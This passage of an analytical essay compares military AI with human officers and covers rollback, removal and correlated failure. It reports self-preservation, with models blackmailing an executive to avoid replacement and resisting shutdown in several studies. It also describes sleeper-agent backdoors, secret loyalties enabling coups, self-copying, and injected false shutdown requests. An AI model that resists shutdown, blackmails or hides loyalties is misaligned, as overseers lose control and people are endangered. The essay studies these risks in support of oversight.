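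Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Some models still misbehaved in runs where they faced only a threat of replacement, or only a conflict between their goal and the company's plans. Instructions forbidding such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it.

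None of these models had a career or a faction, and nobody had trained them to seek power. Giving them a goal and an obstacle to it was enough to make them behave much like officials protecting their jobs.

Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. The emails contained the information a blackmailer would need, the deadline was hours away, and the researchers had left the model few other ways to protect its goal. Anthropic's researchers accepted that a model was unlikely to meet so many strong cues at once in real use. The models may also have been continuing a story in which blackmail was the obvious next step. CNAS replies that misbehaviour in a contrived scenario is still a failure, and that it limits how confidently a developer can vouch for a model in ordinary scenarios.

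CNAS is right about this, especially for military use, because enemies deliberately contrive scenarios. An intelligence service that knew which messages would make a model turn on its operators would try to send them. However, the percentages don't reliably indicate how often a model would turn on its operators in normal service.

Anthropic has since reported that newer Claude models almost never resort to blackmail in this test. That is encouraging, but the scenario is now famous, and later models may have read about it during training. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of runs when it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent when it wrote that it was being tested. A model that recognises the scenario could therefore score very well without having changed much.

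### Ambition supplied by people

Even an AI system with no goals of its own can serve someone who has them. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes two ways this could happen. A system with a singular loyalty openly obeys one person or a small group, while one with a secret loyalty only appears to serve the public or the law. Both scenarios depend on AI being far more capable than it was in 2025 and on governments having put it in charge of important institutions.

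Today even a dictator needs soldiers, and each of them might refuse. If a coup needs 20 commanders and each independently has an 80 percent chance of going along, the chance that all 20 do is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 percent. If Singh is right, their choices won't be independent, because each commander is watching the rest, so a confident plotter has better odds. But he still has to persuade people. He wouldn't have to if the commanders' troops were replaced by robots that all obeyed him.

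AI systems could become loyal to a single person by legal means. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a tense rivalry is rushing to replace soldiers with robots, and its head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state but never specifies which takes priority, so in some situations they will carry out an illegal order. Davidson says on AXRP that current US law might allow someone to program military robots simply to follow the president's instructions. American soldiers, by contrast, are strongly committed to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

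Secret loyalties would be harder to arrange and harder to find. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies. If a company's AI systems did most of its research, its chief executive could order them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models. Those models could pass the loyalty on to later ones, until some of them were running military equipment, and no other human would need to know.

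An experiment by Anthropic researchers suggests that tests could miss such a loyalty and retraining could fail to remove it. The researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a particular trigger appeared. One wrote safe computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training, including training on inputs designed to provoke it. The researchers put the behaviour there deliberately, as someone building a secret loyalty would, so the experiment doesn't show that it arises by accident.

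Davidson thinks a coup might succeed if only 10 percent of a country's military AI were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The loyal systems could seize the capital before anyone stopped them. In this case, a lack of ambition among the other 90 percent would help the plotter, because systems with no stake in politics might also have no reason to defend the government.

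Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup, and have auditors examine the models' training data and training code. CNAS similarly says that governments deciding on high-stakes uses need to understand what happened during training, because testing a model's outputs is not enough. These precautions seem sensible, and they are easier to introduce before a country's leaders depend on the systems, since an ambitious leader would have strong reason to block them later.

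### Fear of punishment, and refusal

Soldiers' motives have sometimes stopped a coup. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, then a Soviet republic, held out in its parliament building, surrounded by a large crowd of supporters. Some tank crews went over to his side, and officers in Alpha, a KGB special forces unit, balked at storming the building. The assault never took place, and the coup collapsed on August 21.

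Those who refused seem to have had mixed reasons. Some didn't want to kill civilians or doubted that the orders were legal, while others probably feared being blamed if the coup failed. Fear of punishment usually makes soldiers obey, but here it probably led some to refuse. An AI system without that fear would have had one less reason to hesitate, and it would have had no reason at all unless its developers had trained it to care about civilians or the law.

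A system without human motives is not deterred by punishment and is unlikely to refuse an unlawful order on its own. The lack of deterrence matters most when a lawful government is in control, while under a usurper the main problem is that the system is unlikely to refuse orders.

Fear of punishment can also make a rogue commander harder to stop. An officer who expects to hang if his coup fails has a good reason to keep fighting after it starts to go wrong. A system that doesn't care about punishment lacks that reason, although it may keep going because its goal is unfinished. Punishment can also fail completely with people, as it did after the Mukden Incident.

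Retraining a model after it misbehaves usually works differently from punishing a person. A court martial deters other officers because they can imagine being tried themselves. Retraining changes the model's behaviour directly, whether or not the model anticipated it. If a model did anticipate retraining and aimed to keep its current goals, the threat could teach it to hide them.

An armed force can still court-martial an officer who removes a system's safeguard, and a government can fine a supplier that conceals a failed test. Officers and suppliers have careers and money to lose, so Feaver's inequality applies to them in full. The threat of punishment makes human carelessness and sabotage less likely, but it does not deter the model.

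### Building in the capacity to refuse

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, said that democracies survive partly because each faction expects to do better by following the rules than by breaking them, and partly because soldiers would refuse to join a coup. If AI replaces the soldiers, someone has to build an equivalent refusal into it and let others verify that the refusal works.

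Shulman's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that most people today want autonomous weapons to follow human instructions and not make their own decisions. That is reasonable while AI systems are a small part of an armed force, because human soldiers can still refuse orders. It becomes dangerous once most of the force is AI and all of it obeys the same general.

In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI". They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break a broad range of laws, even when the people they serve order them to. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and will commit crimes for them. Under their proposal, the law would give AI agents duties of their own without having to give them rights. Forethought likewise wants the documents that set out a model's intended behaviour to require it to follow the law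 and not help with a coup.

Law-following AI would be most useful against an abrupt military coup, in which the orders are plainly illegal. It would help less against what Davidson calls an executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his own power. Davidson's example is Venezuela. Such a leader may fill the courts with supporters and change the law, so an AI that strictly obeyed the law would end up obeying him.

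The law can also be unclear when a decision is needed. Investigators argued for decades about whether General Lavelle had permission to bomb North Vietnam, but an AI system planning his raids would have had to decide that day. Shulman mentions crises in Latin America in which the president and congress opposed each other and the army ended up choosing between them. A military AI in that position might do nothing, but then a plotter with a loyal 10 percent of the force could win. It might instead fight for the side it judged lawful, but a mistaken judgement would make it a rogue commander itself. Refusing to act seems safer than intervening, provided nobody controls enough of the force to win while the rest stands still.

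Shulman proposes settling as much as possible in advance. Rival political factions would jointly audit the AI systems, work through possible constitutional crises with AI assistance, and approve the systems' motives, ideally by a large supermajority. Courts might also need to rule on violations much faster than they do now. He admits this would take much foresight and political agreement.

He also thinks that refusing illegal orders isn't enough if a usurper can reprogram the machines, so they would have to resist illegal reprogramming as well. This is risky because the system has to decide which attempts are illegal, and if it mistakes a repair for an illegal attempt, it will fight the engineers. It would be safer to put the protection outside the model, so that the model doesn't decide who can change it. A separate lock could block any change to the weights until, say, the defence ministry,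 a court and a committee of the legislature had all approved it, much as two people have to act together to launch a nuclear weapon.

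## Rolling back a model, and what resists its removal

A government would usually get rid of a faulty military AI by rollback, which means replacing the deployed model with an earlier version. An army can dismiss a general, but it can't turn him back into the officer he was five years ago. However, a lock that stops a usurper from changing the AI also slows down a lawful government that needs to replace it.

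### How a rollback works

Before anything goes wrong, operators have to store the weights of every model version they deploy. They should also keep the software, settings and standing instructions that went with each version, because the same weights can behave differently under different instructions. If they record a digital fingerprint of each file somewhere else, they can later check that nobody has altered the file.

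To roll back a model that runs on central servers, operators load the old version beside the faulty one and redirect users' requests to it. They may redirect a small share first, in case the old version no longer works with tools that have changed since. If the model runs aboard drones or vehicles, technicians have to overwrite the software on each machine. At ten minutes per drone, 50 technicians would need about 33 hours to update 10,000 drones, and any drone out of contact would keep the faulty version until it returned. Many devices also block the installation of older software, because an attacker could use it to bring back a security flaw that the maker has fixed. An armed force would need a way around this block that an enemy couldn't use.

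Restoring the weights isn't enough if an agent keeps notes, because the restored model may read the faulty version's plans and continue them. Operators can wipe the notes, or reset only the beliefs that came from a bad source, as in Sahoo's drone example. A selective reset could work well against false sensor data, but it is less suitable for a system with a wrong goal, because any of its notes might serve that goal.

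Next, operators cancel every password and access key that the system held or could have seen. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had stolen credentials, which would have kept working even if the model had been replaced.

Finally, operators compare the machines that should be running a model with those that are, to check that no copy of the faulty version is still running. For a drone swarm, Sahoo suggests sending test orders to find which drones still respond. The commander then cuts the unresponsive drones off from the group, regroups the others and tries to recover those cut off, starting with the most dangerous. Researchers have seen leading models try to copy themselves to outside systems without authorisation, and CNAS warns that operators would lose most of their power to change or shut down a copy that could run independently there.

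### What a rollback leaves unchanged

Rolling back a model does not undo what it has already done. Replacing the Anthropic model that uploaded a malicious package would not have removed the package from the 15 systems that ran it. An enemy who has received secret data will keep it. A faulty advisory model's recommendations also stay in other people's plans, so a force that rolled back a targeting model would need to use its logs to find every target the model had suggested and have someone recheck each one.

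The fault may also have spread to other models. CNAS points out that AI systems now help build their successors, for example by generating training data or evaluating new models. A misaligned model in that role could pass on its tendencies or miss problems in the next model. Removing it would not fix the models it had already helped train.

Rolling back to a stored version fixes only flaws that entered after that version was saved. If a wrong goal came from the earliest stage of training, every later version may have it. An owner with good records can look for the point at which the flaw appeared. Suppose the owner has 16 stored versions, the first of which behaves well and the last badly. The owner replays the logged incident on a version near the middle. If that version behaves well, the search continues in the later half, and otherwise in the earlier half. Four rounds are enough to find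 the first bad version, provided that the flaw persisted once it appeared and that the replay triggers it reliably. If the flaw is a secret loyalty whose trigger nobody knows, all 16 versions could appear to behave well.

### The GPT-4o reversal

A commercial rollback in 2025 gives some idea of how long rolling back a model takes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. It flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

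OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. It watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they started the full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. According to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, chief executive Sam Altman announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and said he hoped paying users would follow later that day.

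The whole episode lasted about five days, of which the rollback took one. Detecting the problem took longer, even though ChatGPT had around 500 million users, many of whom complained publicly. A military model would have far fewer users, and most of them couldn't discuss it in public. The change to the system prompt is also a useful precedent, because an armed force could similarly restrict a suspect model within minutes while it prepared the old version, though new instructions are a weak remedy for a system that may be ignoring its instructions.

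OpenAI's tests had missed the sycophancy. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it and later called this the wrong decision. Its release process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The earlier version, whose responses OpenAI described only as "more balanced", therefore probably had a milder form of the same fault.

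### Relieving MacArthur, and the Wagner mutiny

President Truman needed only one order to remove General MacArthur. On April 5, 1951, the House Republican leader read out a letter in which MacArthur supported widening the war in Asia, contrary to Truman's policy. Six days later Truman relieved him and told him to hand over his commands at once to General Matthew Ridgway, who was already leading the Eighth Army in Korea. MacArthur learned of it from a radio report before the official message reached him, but he and everyone under him complied.

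Dismissing MacArthur hurt Truman politically. MacArthur came home to huge crowds and addressed Congress, and the Senate spent seven weeks on hearings about his dismissal and the conduct of the war. Truman's approval rating later fell to about 22 percent, though the stalemate in Korea probably caused much of that drop. A model that an army has withdrawn can't appeal to the public as MacArthur did, but its developer and users can still campaign for it.

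Russia had a much worse experience with Wagner, a private military company that fought for it in Ukraine. On June 10, 2023, the defence ministry ordered all such groups to sign contracts with it by July 1, which would have ended Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin's independence. He refused. On June 23 he accused the army of attacking his camps, and by the next morning his men had seized a military headquarters in the southern city of Rostov-on-Don. A Wagner column then drove towards Moscow, shooting down several Russian aircraft. It turned back that evening after the president of Belarus negotiated a deal. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

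MacArthur's troops obeyed whoever held his post, while many of Prigozhin's fighters were loyal to him personally, and he controlled their weapons. The ministry also gave him three weeks' notice. An AI system on a government's own computers is more like MacArthur, because the government controls the electricity, the network and the weapons. The government also doesn't have to tell the system about a planned replacement. This may matter because the model in Anthropic's blackmail experiment attempted blackmail only after reading emails about its replacement. A system that controlled its own servers, or ran where its owner couldn't reach it, would be more like Prigozhin.

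### Whether models interfere with being shut down

A system might resist removal because it can't finish its task once it is switched off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, began testing whether current models do this. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published a fuller study of this work in 2026, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. The researchers gave 13 models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

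The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the researchers told the models in advance to comply with a shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when they added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2 percent only when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

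These results have two possible explanations. The models may have put their own continued operation, or at least their task, above an order to stop, or they may have received two conflicting orders and been unsure which took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* supports the second explanation. A team there built a similar test in 2025 and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

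| What the model was told | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| To solve the problems, with no advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| That a shutdown message might come, and that it must comply | 84% |
| That complying with shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model would replace it after it was wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had submitted its answers | 100% |

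The 7 percent figure overstates the resistance, because the team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early. The three perfect scores are more informative. By the rule of three, each puts the failure rate for that exact wording below 0.3 percent. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini over 500 runs each. If Gemini had a drive to survive for its own sake, the threat of being wiped should have increased its resistance, but it didn't.

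Evaluation awareness complicates both sets of results. In a third of the runs where Gemini had no advance instructions and failed to comply, its output questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. That share rose to 89 percent among the smaller number of failures after the explicit warning.

One reader of Google DeepMind's post thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. In his view, the models did see that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, but cared more about following explicit instructions. He expected that reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubted that anyone could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. A reply to him distinguished between a model that resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task and one that has learned to preserve itself in general. The experiment is evidence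 only of the first. That kind of resistance would still be dangerous in a military system, because a drone could ignore a recall order to finish its mission even if it didn't care about surviving.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks the Palisade study is poor evidence that they would do so when their actions threatened catastrophe. Nothing in the maths test could hurt anyone. He also notes that most of the resistance after the models were told to comply came from Grok 4. That is fair, but the Google DeepMind team did not test its clearer instructions on Grok 4, so the team's explanation has the least support for the model that resisted most.

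Thorstad also complained that the study covered only one task. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested many more in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted a shutdown request at one of ten points in recordings of AI agents doing programming and other computer tasks, then gave each edited recording to a model to see what it would do next. They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, 150 tasks, six wordings of the request and the ten insertion points. The instructions named a trusted operator, and a model could have the request's digital signature checked before it responded.

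The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 percent on recordings of real developers' work. These rates are far lower than Palisade's, but the experiments differ too much for this to be evidence of progress. If an armed force ran 10,000 agents, a failure rate of 1.4 percent could still leave 140 of them working.

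Some of this was confusion again. In the developers' recordings, models agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing in 18.5 percent of the failures for which the researchers had classified a reason. Models complied most reliably when told that their task was cancelled, which fits Google DeepMind's finding that resistance disappears once there is no unfinished task. The model Kimi K3, after being told that it had nearly used up its computing budget and must stop, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

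But confusion about who was asking can't explain every case. In about 61 percent of the failures on the developers' recordings, the model checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine and still didn't stop. These cases made up a little under 1 percent of all the tests on those recordings. On the other two sets of tasks, most models that failed to comply issued the next command and never refused, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them.

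The signature check also matters for the opposite problem, a model that stops when an enemy tells it to. Biyani and colleagues tested each model with 32 false shutdown requests, hidden in files and other data that it read during the command-line tasks. The models had no way to check a signature. The table compares the results with those for genuine requests.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, signature check available | Ignored a genuine request, no check available | Obeyed a false request |
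|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature check, the models that ignored the fewest genuine requests tended to obey the most false ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro would have been easy to recall, but almost as easy for an enemy to disable. Fable 5 was very hard to fool but ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests. With the check, it ignored none. Armies have used seals and codes against forged orders for centuries, and the same remedy seems to work quite well here.

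All these experiments measure whether a model cooperates with its own shutdown. An owner who controls the computer can stop the program from outside, whether or not the model cooperates. Palisade's models could interfere because they had access to the machine that carried out the shutdown, so an armed force should put the switch where the model can't reach it. Cooperation is still useful for a drone in flight, which will crash if someone cuts the power, but a separate controller could take over and land it.

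The switch probably shouldn't depend on another AI model either. Fortune (2026) described a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more when they knew other models existed in the scenario. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying human loyalty from their training data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A model that supervises others might therefore hesitate to report one if it expected the owner to delete the reported model.

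### Removing Claude from the US military

People may also resist a model's removal. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. The US Defense Department faced more serious resistance in 2026, when it decided to stop using Anthropic's Claude.

The dispute was about contract terms, not misbehaviour like that in the shutdown tests. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. According to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, President Trump ordered federal agencies on February 27 to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to phase out existing systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that he would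 designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

In a March 6 memo, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* says the affected systems included some for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with "no viable alternative". The deadline kept moving. Hegseth's six months would have ended on August 27, and the March memo's 180 days on September 2. A second memo, stamped April 2 and obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), set another 180-day limit, which would have ended on September 29 if counted from that date.

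Many users did not want to comply. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported in March that some were delaying and others were preparing to return to Claude once the dispute was over. Some staff who gave it up were searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Excel. One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". The threat of punishment was therefore making users comply, as Feaver's theory predicts, but it did not reduce their need for the model.

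*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that on September 10 Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models and Maven had switched months before. An official told the BBC on October 5 that all use had ceased. But according to the BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, several people familiar with the matter said the department was still using Claude as recently as the previous week, including through Maven and in operations against Iran. The accounts of Maven conflict. Michael had an interest in describing the move as a success, while the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous and some worked for contractors. Even by the department's own account, use ended 220 days after Hegseth's announcement,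 39 days later than he had allowed.

In November Michael said on television that the department was not using Claude "for sort of war activities" (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), which leaves some room for other uses. In the lawsuits, a California judge ruled for Anthropic in August over the wider federal restrictions, but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation two to one (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

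### Who had the switch

The department said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", as Fortune (2026) reported in March. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the restrictions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. Part of this disagreement was about whether Anthropic could alter or disable a model that the military was already running.

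Anthropic apparently couldn't directly switch off Claude on classified networks. That ability seems to have belonged to the government and the contractors who ran those networks for it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov, the version for government customers, after deployment. The court still found a risk, because Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited tasks the model had reportedly refused, although Anthropic had later resolved these refusals.

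Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that exchanging one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Other work takes longer still. Military Times reported that Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The head of RunSafe Security, a contractor, said that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Michael said that some Maven users preferred the newer ChatGPT and found Grok faster, so the replacement may have been easier than the contractors expected. However, another contractor had said in March that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

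The seven-month withdrawal was possible only because the department was willing to keep using Claude in the meantime, which it could not do with a system it believed was picking the wrong targets. The case also involved a change of supplier, which is harder than a rollback because an older version of the same model would usually fit the existing prompts and need less new training. But if the older versions had the same flaw, the department would have needed to find a new supplier anyway, without seven months to do it.

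### Removal in wartime

A commander who suspects that a model is misaligned has to compare the harm it might do with the cost of working without it. Let p be the probability that it is misaligned, H the harm it would do if it were and stayed in service, L the loss for each day without a working replacement, and D the number of days until there is one. Removing it is worthwhile when

p × H > L × D, or p > L × D / H.

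Suppose that H is 20,000, in whatever units the commander uses to compare losses, and L is 100 a day. If a replacement takes 180 days, he should remove the model only if he is more than 90 percent sure that it is misaligned. If a replacement is ready within a day, 0.5 percent is enough. The more the force depends on the model, the more evidence it needs before removing it, and evidence of misalignment will often be weak.

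War makes this worse by raising L. If the daily loss doubles to 200 and nothing else changes, the required probability for the 180-day replacement is 180 percent, so even a commander who was certain would keep the model. War may also raise H, because a misaligned system can do more damage during a campaign than in peacetime. But commanders will probably give too much weight to the loss from switching off a working tool, because that loss is immediate and visible, while the harm from misalignment may be only suspected.

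D is close to zero for an officer, because his deputy knows the plans and the rest of his staff continue working as before. Ridgway had been fighting in Korea for more than three months when he replaced MacArthur, and the Eighth Army needed no retraining to take his orders. A model that thousands of people use has no ready replacement unless somebody prepares one. Removing it also affects all of those people at once, as if an army had dismissed every staff officer of a certain rank on the same day.

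An armed force can provide a deputy by keeping a second model in regular service. If the second model already has its certificates and does a fifth of the real work, some staff will know how to use it and the prompts will exist, so D might be days instead of months. Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, and that his main aim was now to use several. CNAS advises agencies with sensitive uses to consider buying from at least two independent developers, partly so they can check one model with another.

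A force could also practise removal by switching off its main model for a day during an exercise, without warning, and seeing which work stopped. This would measure L and show which units could no longer do their jobs by hand. The exercise would slow work for a day, which a force in the middle of a war would be reluctant to accept, so it makes sense to start in peacetime. Keeping the second model means paying for and testing two systems, and most users will want whichever is better. The second model also helps only if it doesn't have the same flaw as the first.

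## Copies of one model that fail together

Models with the same flaw could cause a correlated failure, in which many units fail at once from a shared cause. This may be the most serious way in which AI systems are harder to control than officers. Scharre made an early version of this argument in the CNAS report *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). People in the same situation often reach different conclusions, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. But identical weapons run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Scharre therefore wanted armed forces to consider how much harm all the copies of a weapon could do if they failed at once, even if each copy fails less often than a person.

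Backups protect against a failure only if its cause doesn't disable them too. When it does, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Scharre gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which had 13 backup generators in case of a power cut and 30-foot walls against flooding. In 2011 a single earthquake cut the power and caused waves more than 40 feet high, which came over the walls and knocked out 12 of the generators.

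Failure can also spread between units that have no flaw in common. Sahoo describes a swarm in which one compromised drone behaves oddly and its neighbours react defensively. Their reactions make them harder to correct and make them look more suspicious to one another, until the commander loses control of them all. Cutting off the compromised drone early might prevent that, but it wouldn't help if every drone had the same flaw from the start.

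### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming missiles, shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry into the first shootdown. In the early hours of March 23, local time, a Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a kind that homes in on radar. The software's criteria were very broad because they covered missiles available anywhere in the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

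Several safeguards then failed. The Tornado should have answered an electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, but its transmitter had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery had no codes loaded for a simpler version of the query. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could see little of the wider air traffic. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system.

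On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers had broken launch procedures, though the published summary didn't explain how.

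Scharre gives a different account, in which the Patriot system falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator made the battery ready without realising, or remembering, that it would then fire automatically, and the missile it fired hit the F/A-18 for reasons that remain unclear. Both versions are plausible, because an eyewitness account in the AI Incident Database describes false missile tracks that sometimes matched friendly aircraft and sometimes matched nothing. In one command post, a technician from the manufacturer ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot.

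The batteries shared an encrypted identification system and a largely automatic way of operating. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that the identification system had performed very poorly. It had also done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. The automatic way of operating was designed for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles amid 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reported a third incident, in which a Patriot system wrongly tracked another American fighter and the fighter bombed the system's radar.

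But very few of the coalition's roughly 60 batteries fired at friendly aircraft, so this was not a mass failure. The flaws were widespread, but they became deadly only under unusual local conditions, such as a broken transmitter or interference between radars. The Defense Science Board also cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The clearest sign of correlated failure is Central Command's finding that, on April 2, a second battery and a command centre made the same mistake as the first battery when they could have caught it.

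The case also weakens Scharre's contrast between people and machines. The Patriot crews were different people with the same training and the same kind of display. An Army investigation that Scharre cites criticised their whole community for "trusting the system without question". If an armed force trains all its supervisors to trust the same model, their mistakes will be correlated too.

### One rogue unit or a hundred

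A simple calculation with illustrative inputs shows how much correlation could matter. Suppose a force has 100 units, each with a 1 percent chance of going rogue in a given year. If the units are officers who decide independently, the chance that at least one goes rogue is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent, and the chance that all 100 do is practically zero. If they are copies of one model with a shared flaw, there is a 99 percent chance that none goes rogue and a 1 percent chance that all 100 do. The expected number of rogue units is one in both cases.

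If harm were proportional to the number of rogue units, the force would have no reason to prefer either arrangement. But 100 units acting together can usually do far more than 100 times the harm of one. A single rogue drone has 99 loyal ones to stop it, while 100 rogue drones have none. Suppose, then, that harm equals the square of the number of units that go rogue together. With n units and a probability p for each, expected harm is

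independent officers: np(1 − p) + (np)² = 0.99 + 1 ≈ 2

copies with a shared flaw: p × n² = 0.01 × 100² = 100.

The AI force does about 50 times as much expected harm. For the expected harm to be equal, its chance of going rogue would have to be about one-fiftieth of an officer's, or 0.02 percent.

However, officers also conspire. Suppose that a tenth of each officer's 1 percent risk comes from a joint revolt of all 100. The revolt has a 0.1 percent chance, so it adds 0.001 × 100² = 10 to the expected harm. Each officer's remaining 0.9 percent risk is still independent, and together these risks add about 1.7. The total is 11.7, so the AI now has to be only about 8.5 times less likely to go rogue than an officer.

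| Force of 100 units | Chance that at least one goes rogue | Chance that all do | Expected harm | Reduction the AI needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers acting independently | 63% | Practically nil | 2 | 50 times |
| Officers, with a tenth of the risk from a joint revolt | 60% | 0.1% | 11.7 | 8.5 times |
| Copies with a shared flaw | 1% | 1% | 100 | – |

How much safer the AI has to be depends heavily on how much of the human risk comes from conspiracy. It has to be 34 times safer if joint revolts account for a hundredth of that risk, but only twice as safe if they account for half. The worst historical cases suggest a fairly large share. Two staff officers planned the Mukden Incident, but the whole Kwantung Army fought the war that followed, and a coup almost always needs many participants. MacArthur's defiance was closer to a commander acting independently.

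The assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of units is also a guess. If harm grew with the cube, the AI would have to be about 2,000 times safer than officers who never conspired. But if the officers might also revolt together, as assumed earlier, the AI would have to be only about ten times safer, because a revolt of all 100 officers would do as much damage as a failure of all 100 copies. As long as a tenth of the risk from human officers comes from a joint revolt, the AI would never have to be more than ten times safer, however steeply harm rises.

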